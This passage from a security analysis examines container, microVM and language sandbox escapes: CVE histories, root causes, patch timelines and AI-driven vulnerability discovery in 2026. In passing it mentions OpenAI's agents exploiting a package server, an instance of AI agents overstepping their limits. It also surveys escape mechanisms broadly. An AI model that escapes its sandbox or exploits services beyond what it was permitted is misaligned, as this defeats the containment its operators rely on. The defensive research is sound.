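Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, give a better idea of how hard people tried to find them. On 18 August 2026, Vercel announced one for its sandbox with a $1 million prize pool, inviting researchers to get past the sandbox's network restrictions, break out to the host, or both. Yibelo writes that the final tally contained one finding rated critical, the kernel flaw, and that his team had found its starting point within three days. The reported payment was $50,000, which Firerun says was the top of Vercel's range.

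One critical finding against a well-hardened product offers limited reassurance, because three days is a short time and the tally does not include how many people took part or how many hours they spent. A researcher could also have found a vulnerability and kept it, or sold it elsewhere for more than $50,000.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. In March 2025 it added three VMware flaws that together let attackers move from a virtual machine to its host, as well as a flaw that attackers had used to get past Chrome's sandbox on Windows. *容器逃逸*, a page on container escapes from the Taiwanese news site iThome, reports CISA's June 2026 warning that attackers were exploiting a Linux kernel flaw first published in 2022. A count of new CVEs in 2026 would leave out that flaw, even though attackers were using it that year.

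The list is good evidence that an attack happened, but a flaw's absence from it means little, because a flaw can be listed only after someone notices an attack and works out which flaw it used. An attacker who escapes a sandbox may be able to erase the traces, as Karger and Schell did on Multics.

### Who looked, and where they filed it

libkrun's zero is the easiest number in the study to misread. Andronchik and Lokhmakov offer three explanations: the engine has no flaws, nobody has searched for them, or its developers fixed some without requesting CVEs. They consider the first improbable for any substantial program, and libkrun has about 72,000 lines of code, not far below Firecracker's 85,000. They favour the second, having found no public fuzzing of libkrun and no academic study of its security. For this reason they leave it out of their ranking of engines by CVE history and describe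 it as unmeasured.

Even if all engines were searched equally, two years without a CVE would be weak evidence of security. An engine that averages one CVE a year, as Firecracker did in this period, has about a 14% chance of going two years without any. The gap between runc's four CVEs and Firecracker's two is no stronger as evidence. If both had the same underlying rate and CVEs arrived independently, six CVEs would split at least that unevenly about 69% of the time.

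A flaw that affects an engine's users can also be listed under another program's name. In February 2025, Alpaquita Linux's *CVE-2025-24965* (2025) described an escape in crun, an alternative to runc, and noted that Alpaquita's version of crun was unaffected because it left out support for libkrun. The mistake was in the part of crun that starts libkrun's virtual machines. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-24965* rates the flaw as high severity because an attacker who could only build and run a container could change files on the host. The catalogue correctly lists the flaw under crun, so libkrun's count stays at zero.

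gVisor's three CVEs depend on who was looking as well. Google fuzzes gVisor continuously, and bugs that its developers find and fix this way may never receive a CVE. Andronchik and Lokhmakov traced the fixes for all three of gVisor's CVEs and both of Cloud Hypervisor's, and found no sign that a fuzzer had discovered any of them. Two of the gVisor flaws came to light through work by academics at the Hebrew University and Bar-Ilan University on weak random numbers. Had they chosen other software to study, gVisor might have had one CVE in the period. More generally, Andronchik and Lokhmakov warn that a higher count can be a sign of more security work.

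Developers also disagree about what deserves a CVE. In November 2025 Aleksa Sarai, a runc maintainer, announced three container escapes in runc and told the developers of similar programs about them. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, reports that the runtimes crun and youki had similar flaws and that their developers were preparing fixes. LXC appeared to have some as well, but its developers don't treat them as security issues because they consider any container insecure if its administrator account is not separated from the host's. The same mistake can therefore raise runc's CVE count but not LXC's.

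The count also depends on which date is used. Sarai (2026), in *CVE-2026-41579*, disclosed another runc flaw on 13 June 2026, 24 days after the end of Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study period. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-41579* (2026) shows that the CVE number was reserved on 21 April and the record was published on 1 July. Counting by reservation date would give runc five CVEs in the study period instead of four. Whether the fifth is an escape is debatable, because a malicious container image could use it to make a few fixed changes to the host's files, most of them probably harmless. Sarai rated its severity 3.3 out of 10.

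Several other escapes became public after May 2026, but they would have fallen outside the study anyway because of its choice of engines. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) records an escape from Kata Containers, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reports two flaws in a Docker product that exposed files or local connections on the host. Both have been fixed, and neither is known to have been exploited. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) describes a kernel flaw that gave programs in containers full control of the host. The flaw was still unpatched in Ubuntu 26.04 when the attack code was released.

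These problems all affect the count of flaws. A failure rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of hostile programs run in a given sandbox or the hours skilled attackers spent on it. Nobody publishes such figures for these five engines. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor each had two CVEs, but Amazon uses Firecracker to run an enormous number of customers' programs. Two flaws found under that much use and attention can't be equated with two found in a product that few people have attacked.

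### What four runc escapes say about the next six months

Suppose an operator who uses runc wants to know how likely a new escape CVE is in the next six months. The simplest method is to assume that CVEs arrive independently and at a steady average rate. If λ is the average number per year and t is the time in years, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt).

runc had four escape CVEs in two years, so λ is 2. Over half a year the expected number is 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−1), or 63%.

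But three of the four flaws came out on the same day, 5 November 2025, and they were related. Lei Wang of Huawei reported the first, and Li Fubang built on Wang's work to find another way to attack it. They also both reported the second, which Sarai describes as very similar to the first. Li and Tõnis Tiigi of Docker each found the third independently. One discovery had evidently drawn attention to a weak area, which is common in security research and violates the assumption of independence.

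An operator scheduling urgent updates cares more about disclosure dates than about CVE numbers. runc had two disclosure dates in two years, so λ is 1 per year, the expected number over six months is 0.5, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Leaving out the 2024 flaw, which was labelled "limited", would leave one date and lower the chance to 22%.

None of these figures is precise. With only two events in two years, a standard 95% confidence interval for the six-month chance runs from 6% to 84%. The flaw that Sarai disclosed in June 2026 fell within the six months, but it was rated 3.3 out of 10 and might not count as an escape. Even if it does, one event would be too little evidence to choose between forecasts of 39% and 63%.

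A larger problem is that both numbers measure publication. The operator may want to know how likely runc is to contain a usable escape flaw today, and that chance could be much higher. Two of the three flaws from November 2025 affected every known version of runc, and the other went back to a version before 1.0. All three were therefore present on every earlier day of the study period, while runc's count was never higher than one. Sarai had sent the notice to a list for software vendors on 16 October, so some people knew about the flaws before the public did. The maintainers had discussed the type of attack behind the third flaw at conferences, and were still working on a fuller defence when the report arrived. The KVM flaw that Underhill describes would have been missing from any count for about 16 years.

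The number of published flaws can even rise as the danger falls. The notice of 5 November added three flaws to runc's count, but the maintainers released versions that fixed all three the same day. An operator who updated promptly was therefore safer than the day before.

The rate of discovery depends on how many flaws exist and how likely people are to find each one, and both are unknown. A program with 100 hidden flaws, each with a 1% chance of discovery in a year, produces on average one CVE a year. So does a program with two flaws that each have a 50% chance. Their CVE counts would look much the same, but an attacker who searched ten times as effectively as everyone else would find about ten flaws a year in the first program and could never find more than two in the second.

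## What causes escapes?

Escapes have six main causes: memory errors in the software that enforces the boundary, confusion over file paths during set-up, a kernel shared with the host, an interface with too many features to police, misconfiguration, and leaks through shared hardware. An escape can have more than one cause. For example, a memory error in the Linux kernel can let a program out of a container because the container uses the host's kernel.

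Of the seven escapes and possible escapes that Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted, five were file-path flaws, two were memory errors, and none fell under the other headings.

| Engine | Language | File-path flaws | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Go | 4 | 0 |
| Firecracker | Rust | 1 | 1 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Rust | 0 | 1 |
| gVisor | Go | 0 | 0 |
| libkrun | Rust | 0 | 0 |

Go and Rust are memory-safe languages, which automatically prevent most memory errors. The major browsers, operating systems and older hypervisors are mostly written in C or C++, which lack this protection, so the table probably understates how often memory errors have caused escapes since the 1970s.

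### Memory errors

In C and C++, the programmer decides how much memory to reserve and when to release it. One possible mistake is a buffer overflow, like the one in QEMU's floppy controller. Another is a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, even though that memory may now hold other data. Either can let an attacker change data the program relies on, and sometimes take control of the program.

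Large programs contain so many memory operations that some mistakes survive any review. In 2020 Chromium's developers published an analysis of 912 serious security bugs that had affected stable versions of Chrome since 2015. About 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free. In 2019 Diane Hosfelt of Mozilla reviewed the 69 security bugs found by then in the part of Firefox that applies a page's styling, and judged that 51 of them (74%) would have been impossible in Rust. Both counts cover browser bugs in general, and many of those bugs were in code that the sandbox confines. But Chrome's privileged broker is also written in C++, so its programmers can make the same mistakes.

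Chromium's developers have a rule that code should never handle untrusted data, be written in a memory-unsafe language and run with high privileges all at once. Software that enforces a sandbox boundary has to handle untrusted data and usually has high privileges, so under this rule it usually needs to be written in a memory-safe language.

### File paths and timing

Before a container starts, runc and other privileged programs on the host assemble its file tree, connect its devices and copy in its files. They find files by their paths, such as /reports/sales.csv. But part of a path can be a link that leads elsewhere, and the same path can refer to one file inside the container and another on the host.

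*Bulkhead* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 47 high-severity CVEs of this type in container software over the past decade and traces them to two mistakes. In some cases, host software follows a container-controlled path without checking that it stays inside the container. In others, the software checks the path but looks it up again when using it, and the container changes where the path leads between the two lookups.

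The Linux kernel cannot catch either mistake, because it handles the container's files and the host's in a shared layer that does not distinguish between them. Every tool that works across the boundary therefore has to do its own checking. Researchers once designed a way to enforce the boundary in the kernel, but it required intrusive changes and Linux's developers have not adopted it. Faulty code can also look harmless. Docker uses the same routine to copy files within a container and between a container and the host, and it is risky only when the host is involved.

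Fan and colleagues built a tool that gives a language model a description of past flaws and the relevant parts of a program, then tests each suspected flaw in isolation. They ran it on 82 container-related projects and found 20 previously unknown flaws in 18 of them. They expect similar flaws to appear in sandboxes for AI agents and add-ons for graphics processors, because these do the same kind of work with new code.

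Reeves and colleagues studied nine public escape attacks and found that, in every one, something belonging to the host had become accessible from the container. Three attacks used a file handle that the runtime had mishandled, three used a component that lacked access checks, and three exploited a host program that ran in the container's environment or relied on files there.

Their main proposal is to use user namespaces, the Linux feature that makes a container's administrator an ordinary user on the host. This would limit the damage from such leaks without preventing them. The container may still see the host's component, but the kernel refuses access to it. User namespaces stopped seven of the nine attacks. The other two still worked because a host program with administrator rights was acting on objects that the container controlled. Reeves and colleagues also cite a 2020 industry survey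 in which 58% of containers ran as administrator.

One of the two remaining attacks was on runc. The proposed fix, which runc's developers had also suggested, was to change runc so that it opens a directory once and keeps using the open handle instead of looking up the path again. The handle keeps referring to the same directory even if someone changes where the path leads.

### How runc's flaws came back

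Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify 13 of runc's 16 historical CVEs as escapes. Many resemble one another. A flaw from 2019, two from 2023 and the three from November 2025 all arose in the set-up code that handles procfs, the special files through which Linux exposes information and settings.

runc's maintainers fixed the 2019 flaw, a timing error in how runc attached storage to a container. In 2021 they changed the way runc looked up paths in order to fix another flaw. According to Fan and colleagues, this accidentally brought back the 2019 error, which went unnoticed until 2023. NVD's *CVE-2023-27561* records the 2023 flaw as a regression of the earlier one.

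The 2019 repair was also incomplete. Sarai calls it "fairly limited", because it made runc check that it was writing to the right kind of file, but not to the right file. One of the November 2025 flaws let attackers exploit that gap. The other two came from similar mistakes in other set-up steps.

The maintainers made broader changes this time. Their November release included more than 20 patches, which they did not sort by CVE because several helped to fix more than one. They also audited every operation in which runc writes to a file and found no others that looked dangerous. On busy machines, the stricter checks could misclassify ordinary activity as an attack and prevent a container from starting. Sarai estimated the worst-case failure rate at about 3%, and the maintainers added more retries before the public release.

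Seven months later, Sarai announced the low-severity flaw described in the previous section. Set-up code had again followed a path that a container image could redirect. The November audit may have missed the flaw because it looked at writes, whereas this code deleted files and created links. The maintainers fixed the code by making it use open handles, the approach that Reeves and colleagues had endorsed in 2021. runc had adopted that approach gradually, and any code still using paths could contain a similar flaw.

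### A kernel shared with the host

A flaw in any part of the host's kernel that a container can reach could allow an escape, and some of those parts get little use or scrutiny. Antipov (2026), in *18 лет в ядре Linux* ("18 years in the Linux kernel"), reports SCTPhantom, a flaw that dates back to a Linux version released in 2008. It is named after SCTP, a network protocol that few programs use. An attacker could use the flaw to gain administrator rights and get out of a container.

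In 2018 Lin and colleagues tested how well containers block attacks. They collected 223 exploits, chose 88 typical ones and ran them inside containers with default settings. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) reports that 50 of the 88 (56.82%) succeeded. The exploits had various aims, so this is not an escape rate. Lin and colleagues also found that filters on system calls and limits on the administrator's powers did more to stop attacks that sought administrator rights than the separate file trees and process lists that make a container look like its own machine.

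Giving the sandbox its own kernel changes which flaws can lead to an escape. Andronchik and Lokhmakov discuss three recent kernel flaws that affect containers directly. In a microVM, the same flaws would normally give an attacker control of only the guest kernel. gVisor largely avoids them because it does not pass the relevant requests to the host. But a microVM still relies on the host's kernel to run the virtual machine and carry its network traffic, and both 2026 virtual machine escapes described in the previous section used flaws in that kernel.

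### An interface too rich to police

Language sandboxes are hard to secure because a modern language has thousands of built-in functions and objects, many of which give access to others. The sandbox's developers have to find every chain of these that leads to a dangerous operation, and new versions of the language add more chains.

Holzinger, Triller and colleagues collected 87 public Java exploits for *An In-Depth Study of More Than Ten Years of Java Exploitation* (2016), reduced each to its essentials and sorted them by cause. The exploits relied on nine weaknesses. One was access to internal classes that applets were never supposed to use. Another was the confused deputy, a trusted routine that uses its privileges on behalf of code that lacks them. Java was meant to prevent this by checking the chain of callers, but some library methods checked only their immediate caller.

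AlHamdan and Staicu reviewed 15 JavaScript sandboxes and searched vulnerability databases and project pages for known breakouts. The ten language-level sandboxes had 32 known breakouts in total, nearly half in vm2. The five that used separate processes, threads or copies of the JavaScript engine had none.

That contrast is weaker than it looks, because few people used the five. One had 62 downloads a week, while vm2 had millions. AlHamdan and Staicu also found problems in two of them. One was the flaw in isolated-vm's object sharing, and the other was in jailed, which ran untrusted code in a separate process but left powerful built-in functions available there.

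About 17 hours of automated testing found problems in five of six sandboxes. One new escape affected both vm2 and SandTrap, an academic research sandbox, because both were built on the same Node.js module.

A sandbox can shrink its interface by passing only copies of data across the boundary. AlHamdan and Staicu consider this inherently safer, but it gives up the object sharing that helped make vm2 popular.

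### Misconfiguration

Restrictions sometimes stop legitimate programs from working, and the quickest fix is to remove the restriction. Haq and colleagues list misconfiguration among the root causes of attacks on containers. Their examples include leaving network ports exposed and running a container in privileged mode, which gives it most of the host administrator's powers.

The operator does not always make this choice. Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined whether an operator could add seven standard Linux protections to each of the five products, including a system call filter and a cap on the number of processes. runc supports all seven. But Daytona, which uses runc, always starts its containers in privileged mode, and no setting changes this. An operator would have to edit Daytona's source code to add five of the protections. Privileged mode blocks four of these, and Daytona has no option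 for the fifth, the process cap. Adding that option would take a few lines of code, but removing privileged mode would take more work because other parts of the product depend on it.

Better defaults would help operators who never change a setting. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025), from the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, describes an effort by two industry groups to standardise secure settings for container runtimes. Such a standard would not protect users of a product that overrides the defaults, as Daytona overrides Docker's.

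### Leaks through shared hardware

Programs on the same processor often share its caches, small stores of recently used data, so one program's activity can change another's speed. Lampson's covert channel relied on such changes, but it worked only if the program that held the secret cooperated.

Spectre and Meltdown, two related flaws published at the same time, exploit the way processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces stay in the cache and can reveal data that the attacker had no permission to read. Haq and colleagues note that a malicious container could use Meltdown to learn about the kernel and every other container on the machine.

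Stronger software boundaries do not necessarily stop microarchitectural attacks, which exploit how the processor works. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (Weissman et al., 2023) found that Firecracker offered little protection of its own against known attacks. One attack worked against Firecracker's virtual machines but not against ordinary processes outside them. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (Dipta et al., 2024) used changes in the processor's speed to identify which software was running in a neighbouring sandbox. The identification was correct more than 70% of the time for every sandbox tested, including gVisor and Firecracker.

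These leaks recur because sharing and guessing make processors fast. Chip makers and kernel developers have blocked many of the known attacks, often with some loss of speed, but researchers keep finding variants. The attacks reveal data but do not by themselves give control of the host. They are most serious for a cloud company whose customers share machines. An operator can avoid much of the risk by running untrusted code on a dedicated machine that holds no secrets.

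### What safer languages and proofs remove

Rust would have prevented roughly three-quarters of the bugs in Hosfelt's count, but the Andronchik and Lokhmakov study shows that Rust programs can still have memory errors. The Rust hypervisors Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had an out-of-bounds write and a use-after-free, respectively, both in simulated devices. A hypervisor has to share memory with the guest and the host's kernel, and Rust's compiler cannot track what the guest and kernel do with that memory. Programmers put code that accesses this shared memory in sections marked "unsafe" and have to check those sections themselves.

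Compilers are another exception. Wasmtime is a Rust program, but Rust's checks do not cover the machine code it generates from other people's programs. The Hacker News reports that one of the two critical flaws from October 2026 affected only ARM64 processors. Google has described a similar problem in Chrome's JavaScript engine, where most vulnerabilities are subtle logic errors that an attacker can turn into memory corruption. A safer language would not remove those errors, which is partly why Google built an extra barrier around the engine.

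Memory safety does even less to prevent file-path flaws, because a program can follow the wrong path without breaking any rule about memory. runc's escapes all occurred in Go, and youki, a container runtime written in Rust, had the same type of flaw in November 2025. NVD's *CVE-2025-62596* describes one case, in which youki did not check strictly enough where it was writing. GCVE's *CVE-2025-62161* (2025) records another, under almost the same title as one of runc's. Firecracker's path flaw was in its jailer, the helper program meant to confine Firecracker.

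Formal verification can go further by proving mathematically that a program does only what its specification allows. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein and colleagues (2009) proved this for the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, ruling out errors such as buffer overflows and use-after-free. The proof took about 20 person-years, and the work exposed 144 defects in code that had already been tested.

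seL4 is so small partly because it leaves file systems, network software and most device drivers to ordinary programs outside the kernel. A path flaw in one of those programs would be outside the proof, although the kernel would limit the damage to whatever that program was allowed to use. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018), in *The Jury Is In*, went through more than a hundred critical Linux flaws and judged that 96% would not have been critical in a system with this structure. Heiser helped to create seL4, and the result is a judgement on paper, not a test. Adopting such a design would also mean replacing or isolating much of the Linux software that sandboxes now rely on.

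The seL4 proof assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes. Klein's group later proved that seL4 can keep information from passing between programs, but they excluded timing channels, so Spectre remained possible. The proof also doesn't prevent an operator from granting a program too much access, in which case the kernel will enforce the wrong policy.

Proofs can cover path handling if someone states the rule precisely. Fan and colleagues do this for repairs that their tool generates with a language model. The tool models the file operation and searches for any order of events in which the repaired code would act on a file outside the container. If it finds one, the language model writes another repair. The same check makes sure that legitimate paths still work. It covers only the modeled operation, so developers need a new check when they add a set-up step.

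## How long do escape flaws stay open?

Code in a sandbox can use an escape flaw from the day a programmer introduces it until the day the operator installs a fix. That time has three parts. In the first, nobody knows about the flaw. In the second, someone has discovered it and the maintainers are preparing a fix. The third, called the patch lag, runs from the release of the fix until the operator installs it.

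One of the runc flaws that Aleksa Sarai announced in November 2025 shows all three. It affected every known version of runc, which Docker first released in June 2015. The last date in the table is illustrative and assumes that the operator installs updates on the first Monday of each month.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | runc's first release contains the flaw | |
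| 16 October 2025 | Sarai privately notifies software vendors | about 10 years and 4 months |
| 5 November 2025 | The maintainers publish the flaw and a fixed version | 20 days |
| 1 December 2025 | The operator installs the fixed version | 26 days |

Researchers found the flaw some time before 16 October 2025, so the repair took longer than 20 days. Even so, as far as anyone knows, the flaw was undiscovered for roughly 99% of its life. The risk rose on 5 November, when anyone could read a description of the flaw and attackers no longer had to find it unaided.

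### From introduction to discovery

The best measurements come from the Linux kernel, because its developers often record which earlier change introduced the mistake they are fixing. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner et al., 2026) used these records to study 6,464 CVEs issued since February 2024, when the kernel project began assigning its own CVE numbers. It followed the flaws through six long-term branches, older versions of the kernel that receive fixes for years. The median time from introduction to fix was 1,976 days (5.4 years). More than 89% of the fixes took over a year, and only 1.4% arrived within a month.

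Repair time is probably a small part of these figures. According to Przymus and colleagues, kernel developers typically write, review and accept a fix within hours or days of confirming a vulnerability, though porting it to older branches can take longer. Half of the fixes added no more than four lines of code.

The median flaw stayed open for 3.0 years in the newest kernel branch, 6.12, and 7.3 years in the oldest, 5.4. Przymus and colleagues conclude that newer kernels get fixes sooner, but part of the difference comes from the age of the code. Version 5.4 dates from 2019, so a flaw fixed there in 2024 was usually at least four years old, while version 6.12 also contains newer code with newer flaws.

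Severity ratings made almost no difference to how long flaws stayed open. Flaws rated critical lasted a median of 2,115 days, compared with 1,562 for those rated low. Przymus and colleagues suggest that practical matters, such as who maintains the code and how busy they are, matter more than ratings. But they measure from when the flaw enters the code, and developers can't respond to a rating until they know the flaw exists. The result is therefore weak evidence of how fast developers deal with a critical flaw after someone reports it.

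Jenny Guanni Qu of the investment firm Pebblebed found much shorter lifetimes in a broader collection of 125,183 kernel bug fixes going back to 2005. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, with a median of 0.7 years, and 86.5% were found within five years, according to Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* The oldest, a buffer overflow in networking code, lasted 20.7 years.

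The gap between 0.7 and 5.4 years has several causes. As It's FOSS's *Linux Kernel Bugs Hide for 2+ Years on Average* points out, Qu counted bugs of all kinds. Ordinary bugs often cause failures that users report, whereas a security flaw can sit in code that works correctly for honest users. Przymus and colleagues counted a flaw once for each affected version, which gives old flaws extra weight because more versions contain them. Qu's records begin in 2005, so a bug fixed in 2008 could show a life of three years at most. Among bugs fixed in 2025, almost 20% had lasted five years or more, compared with 13.5% in Qu's full collection.

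Both studies miss some long-lived flaws. Neither can include flaws that nobody has found. Przymus and colleagues also left out cases without both an introduction date and a fix date, more than a quarter of the total, so a flaw still open in a branch would not appear. The kernel's current change history starts in April 2005, and many older flaws are recorded as introduced then because the history goes back no further, which makes their lifetimes look shorter than they were.

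Well-known escape flaws have stayed open for periods at the upper end of this range. The error in QEMU's floppy disk controller lasted 11 years, and the KVM flaw fixed in June 2026 lasted about 16. These flaws are not a representative sample, because a flaw's age is partly what makes it newsworthy.

### From discovery to fix

Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured how long the developers of three sandbox engines took to release fixes after flaws were publicly disclosed. They used each engine's whole CVE history, not just the two years covered by their other counts.

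| Engine | CVEs | Fixed on the day of disclosure | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 16 | 15 | 26 days |
| Firecracker | 5 | 5 | 0 days |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 3 | 3 | 0 days |

The same-day fixes mostly result from how these projects handle reports. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately, and the public learns about it only when a fix is ready. The time from public disclosure to fix is then zero, whether the repair took a week or six months. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call the figure an artefact of their data and advise against reading it as a sign of fast repair.

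It does show that the arrangement works. Flaws in these engines almost never became public before a fix existed. The one exception was the runc flaw that was accidentally reintroduced in 2021, because material about the original flaw was already public when someone noticed it was back.

A better measure would start with the private report, but advisories often leave out that date. The finder's disclosure policy may set an upper limit. According to the security firm VulnCheck, the AI company Anthropic, which reports many flaws found by its models, gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes the details, and may add 14 days if they are making progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to shorten the period to 30 days in January 2027 for high- and critical-severity flaws. A shorter deadline brings operators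 the fix sooner if maintainers can meet it, but otherwise attackers may learn of the flaw while it is still open.

### Silent fixes

gVisor's developers usually work in a different order. They fix a flaw and release the new version without an announcement, and the CVE follows months later. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found this pattern in all four gVisor CVEs from recent years. None of the four was an escape.

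| What the flaw affected | Release with the fix | CVE published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of mounted file systems | 2 December 2023 | 15 May 2024 | 165 |
| Privileges attached to program files | 23 March 2024 | 28 March 2025 | 370 |
| Predictable network port numbers | 12 November 2023 | 30 January 2025 | 445 |
| Weak random numbers | 30 October 2023 | 30 January 2025 | 458 |

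Operators who installed every new version of gVisor were protected long before the CVEs appeared, but those who waited for a CVE before updating could have run the flawed code for up to 15 months without warning.

gVisor is open source, so anyone could read the changes during those months. One change, according to its description, gave the networking code cryptographically secure random numbers, which suggests that the earlier ones were not secure. A fix can also draw attention to similar mistakes nearby. In April 2026, two and a half years after that change, gVisor's developers replaced the same weak source of random numbers in five more places.

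Silent fixing lets developers release a repair without waiting for paperwork or describing the flaw to attackers. Fixing first is also common elsewhere. The kernel's CVE team reviews changes that are already in a stable release and then decides which ones should get a CVE number. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite a study by Heng and colleagues in which about 86% of 312 CVEs in Java software were fixed before disclosure, though that figure may not apply to sandboxes.

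The approach suits people who install every release. It works badly for a company whose rules allow updates only in response to a published vulnerability, because its machines may stay unprotected when a careful reader of the source code already knows what to attack.

### From fix to installation

A patched engine doesn't protect an operator until the product built on it adopts the new version. Many products pin the engine, meaning their settings name one exact version that every installation uses. Pinning lets developers test the product and engine together once and rely on that combination afterwards, but it also keeps out security fixes until someone changes the version number.

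In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that one of the five products they studied had kept the same engine version for 399 days and another for 471. The first product's project had published newer builds of the engine that month, but the default settings still pointed to the old one. The second product's engine version was written into a set-up script and no automatic process updated it, although the engine's developers had released 12 newer versions. Either product may have moved to a newer version since.

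If the operator in the runc example had waited 471 days for the fix, it would have received it on 19 February 2027. The longest delay between disclosure and fix for any of the three engines was 26 days. How long an operator stayed exposed to a published flaw therefore depended far more on how quickly the product was updated than on how quickly the engine's maintainers fixed the flaw.

This delay was not consistently shorter for stronger sandboxes. Daytona, whose containers offer the weakest isolation of the five, takes runc from Docker by default and had every runc fix from the study period. Andronchik and Lokhmakov first concluded that Daytona was missing fixes, because they assumed it used the Linux distribution's runc package. The maintainers of that package had declined to add some fixes that required overly intrusive changes. Two companies can therefore run the same product and have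 different flaws, depending on where each got its copy of the engine.

gVisor avoids pinning because the engine and the product are the same program, but the operator still has to install new releases. With a hosted service, the provider does the updating, and customers may have no way to check it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not determine from public information which engine version one hosted service was running.

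### The surge of 2026

AI has changed all three parts of this timetable, most visibly discovery. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by the afternoon of 13 November. CVE.ICU, a website that also tracks CVEs, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to the use of AI to search for flaws. Microsoft's monthly security releases have grown even faster. They covered about 100 flaws on average before June and 1,415 in October, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

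The figures for Microsoft come from Talos, the threat research unit of the network company Cisco. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If so, the surge partly reflects the discovery of flaws that might have stayed hidden for years longer. Studies may therefore report longer flaw lifetimes for a while, because they can measure a flaw's lifetime only after someone has found it.

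AI has also found flaws in sandbox engines. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. It includes the memory error in Firecracker's simulated devices that Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted as a possible escape, and the low-severity runc flaw from June 2026. Both projects released fixes.

Many other projects have not kept up. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to the dashboard's totals quoted in a message to Openwall's (2026) mailing list on open-source security. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known patch had doubled to 12%, but the number without one had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

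Other findings have not yet reached maintainers. Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 6,009 to be real, but only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers. Anthropic describes human review as the slowest step.

Not all of the 4,458 unpatched reports are dangerous holes. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without an independent check and warns that some may be false alarms. Even a confirmed bug may be in code that attackers can't normally reach. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reported findings were duplicates, which the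 company no longer counts.

VulnCheck gives a much lower number of repairs, 217, and says that Anthropic recorded only 15 new fixes between September and November while adding nearly 12,000 findings. Both numbers come from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that the 217 are entries marked as fixed in a separate ledger of individual findings. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticism against Anthropic's figures and found that part of it holds, while part relies on a reading that the figures don't support. By either count, most of the reported flaws still had no known fix.

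Keeping these flaws confidential offers less protection than it once did, because someone else with a capable model may find them too. VulnCheck noticed several entries where a patch came out before Anthropic's report, and suggests that the maintainers or another researcher may have found those flaws first. An attacker searching the same code could also find them, and would have no reason to report them. The same applies to programs outside the sandbox, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents exploited.

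### How soon attackers follow

Attackers were often quick even before language models existed. Przymus and colleagues cite research by Frei and colleagues on 14,000 vulnerabilities published between 1996 and 2006. When working attack code appeared for one of these, it appeared within a month of disclosure 95% of the time. The security firm Mandiant put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023.

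Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Between January and August 2026, 141 flaws went from disclosure to known exploitation, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, *Google*, 2026). The monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

Google's researchers attribute the increase to rapid attacks using high-risk flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. They think attackers may be using language models to compare a program's old and new versions, read the announcement and turn an already fixed flaw into a working attack. This would make patch lag more dangerous even if it didn't get longer. It would also weaken the case for silent fixes, which protect best when few people have the time or skill to work out what a change repaired.

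Most flaws are still never exploited. Cornelißen reports that, by VulnCheck's figures, the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. For 2025, CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck counted 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000, or about 1%. So far, flaws found by AI don't appear to be exploited more often. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs it had credited to Anthropic by November.

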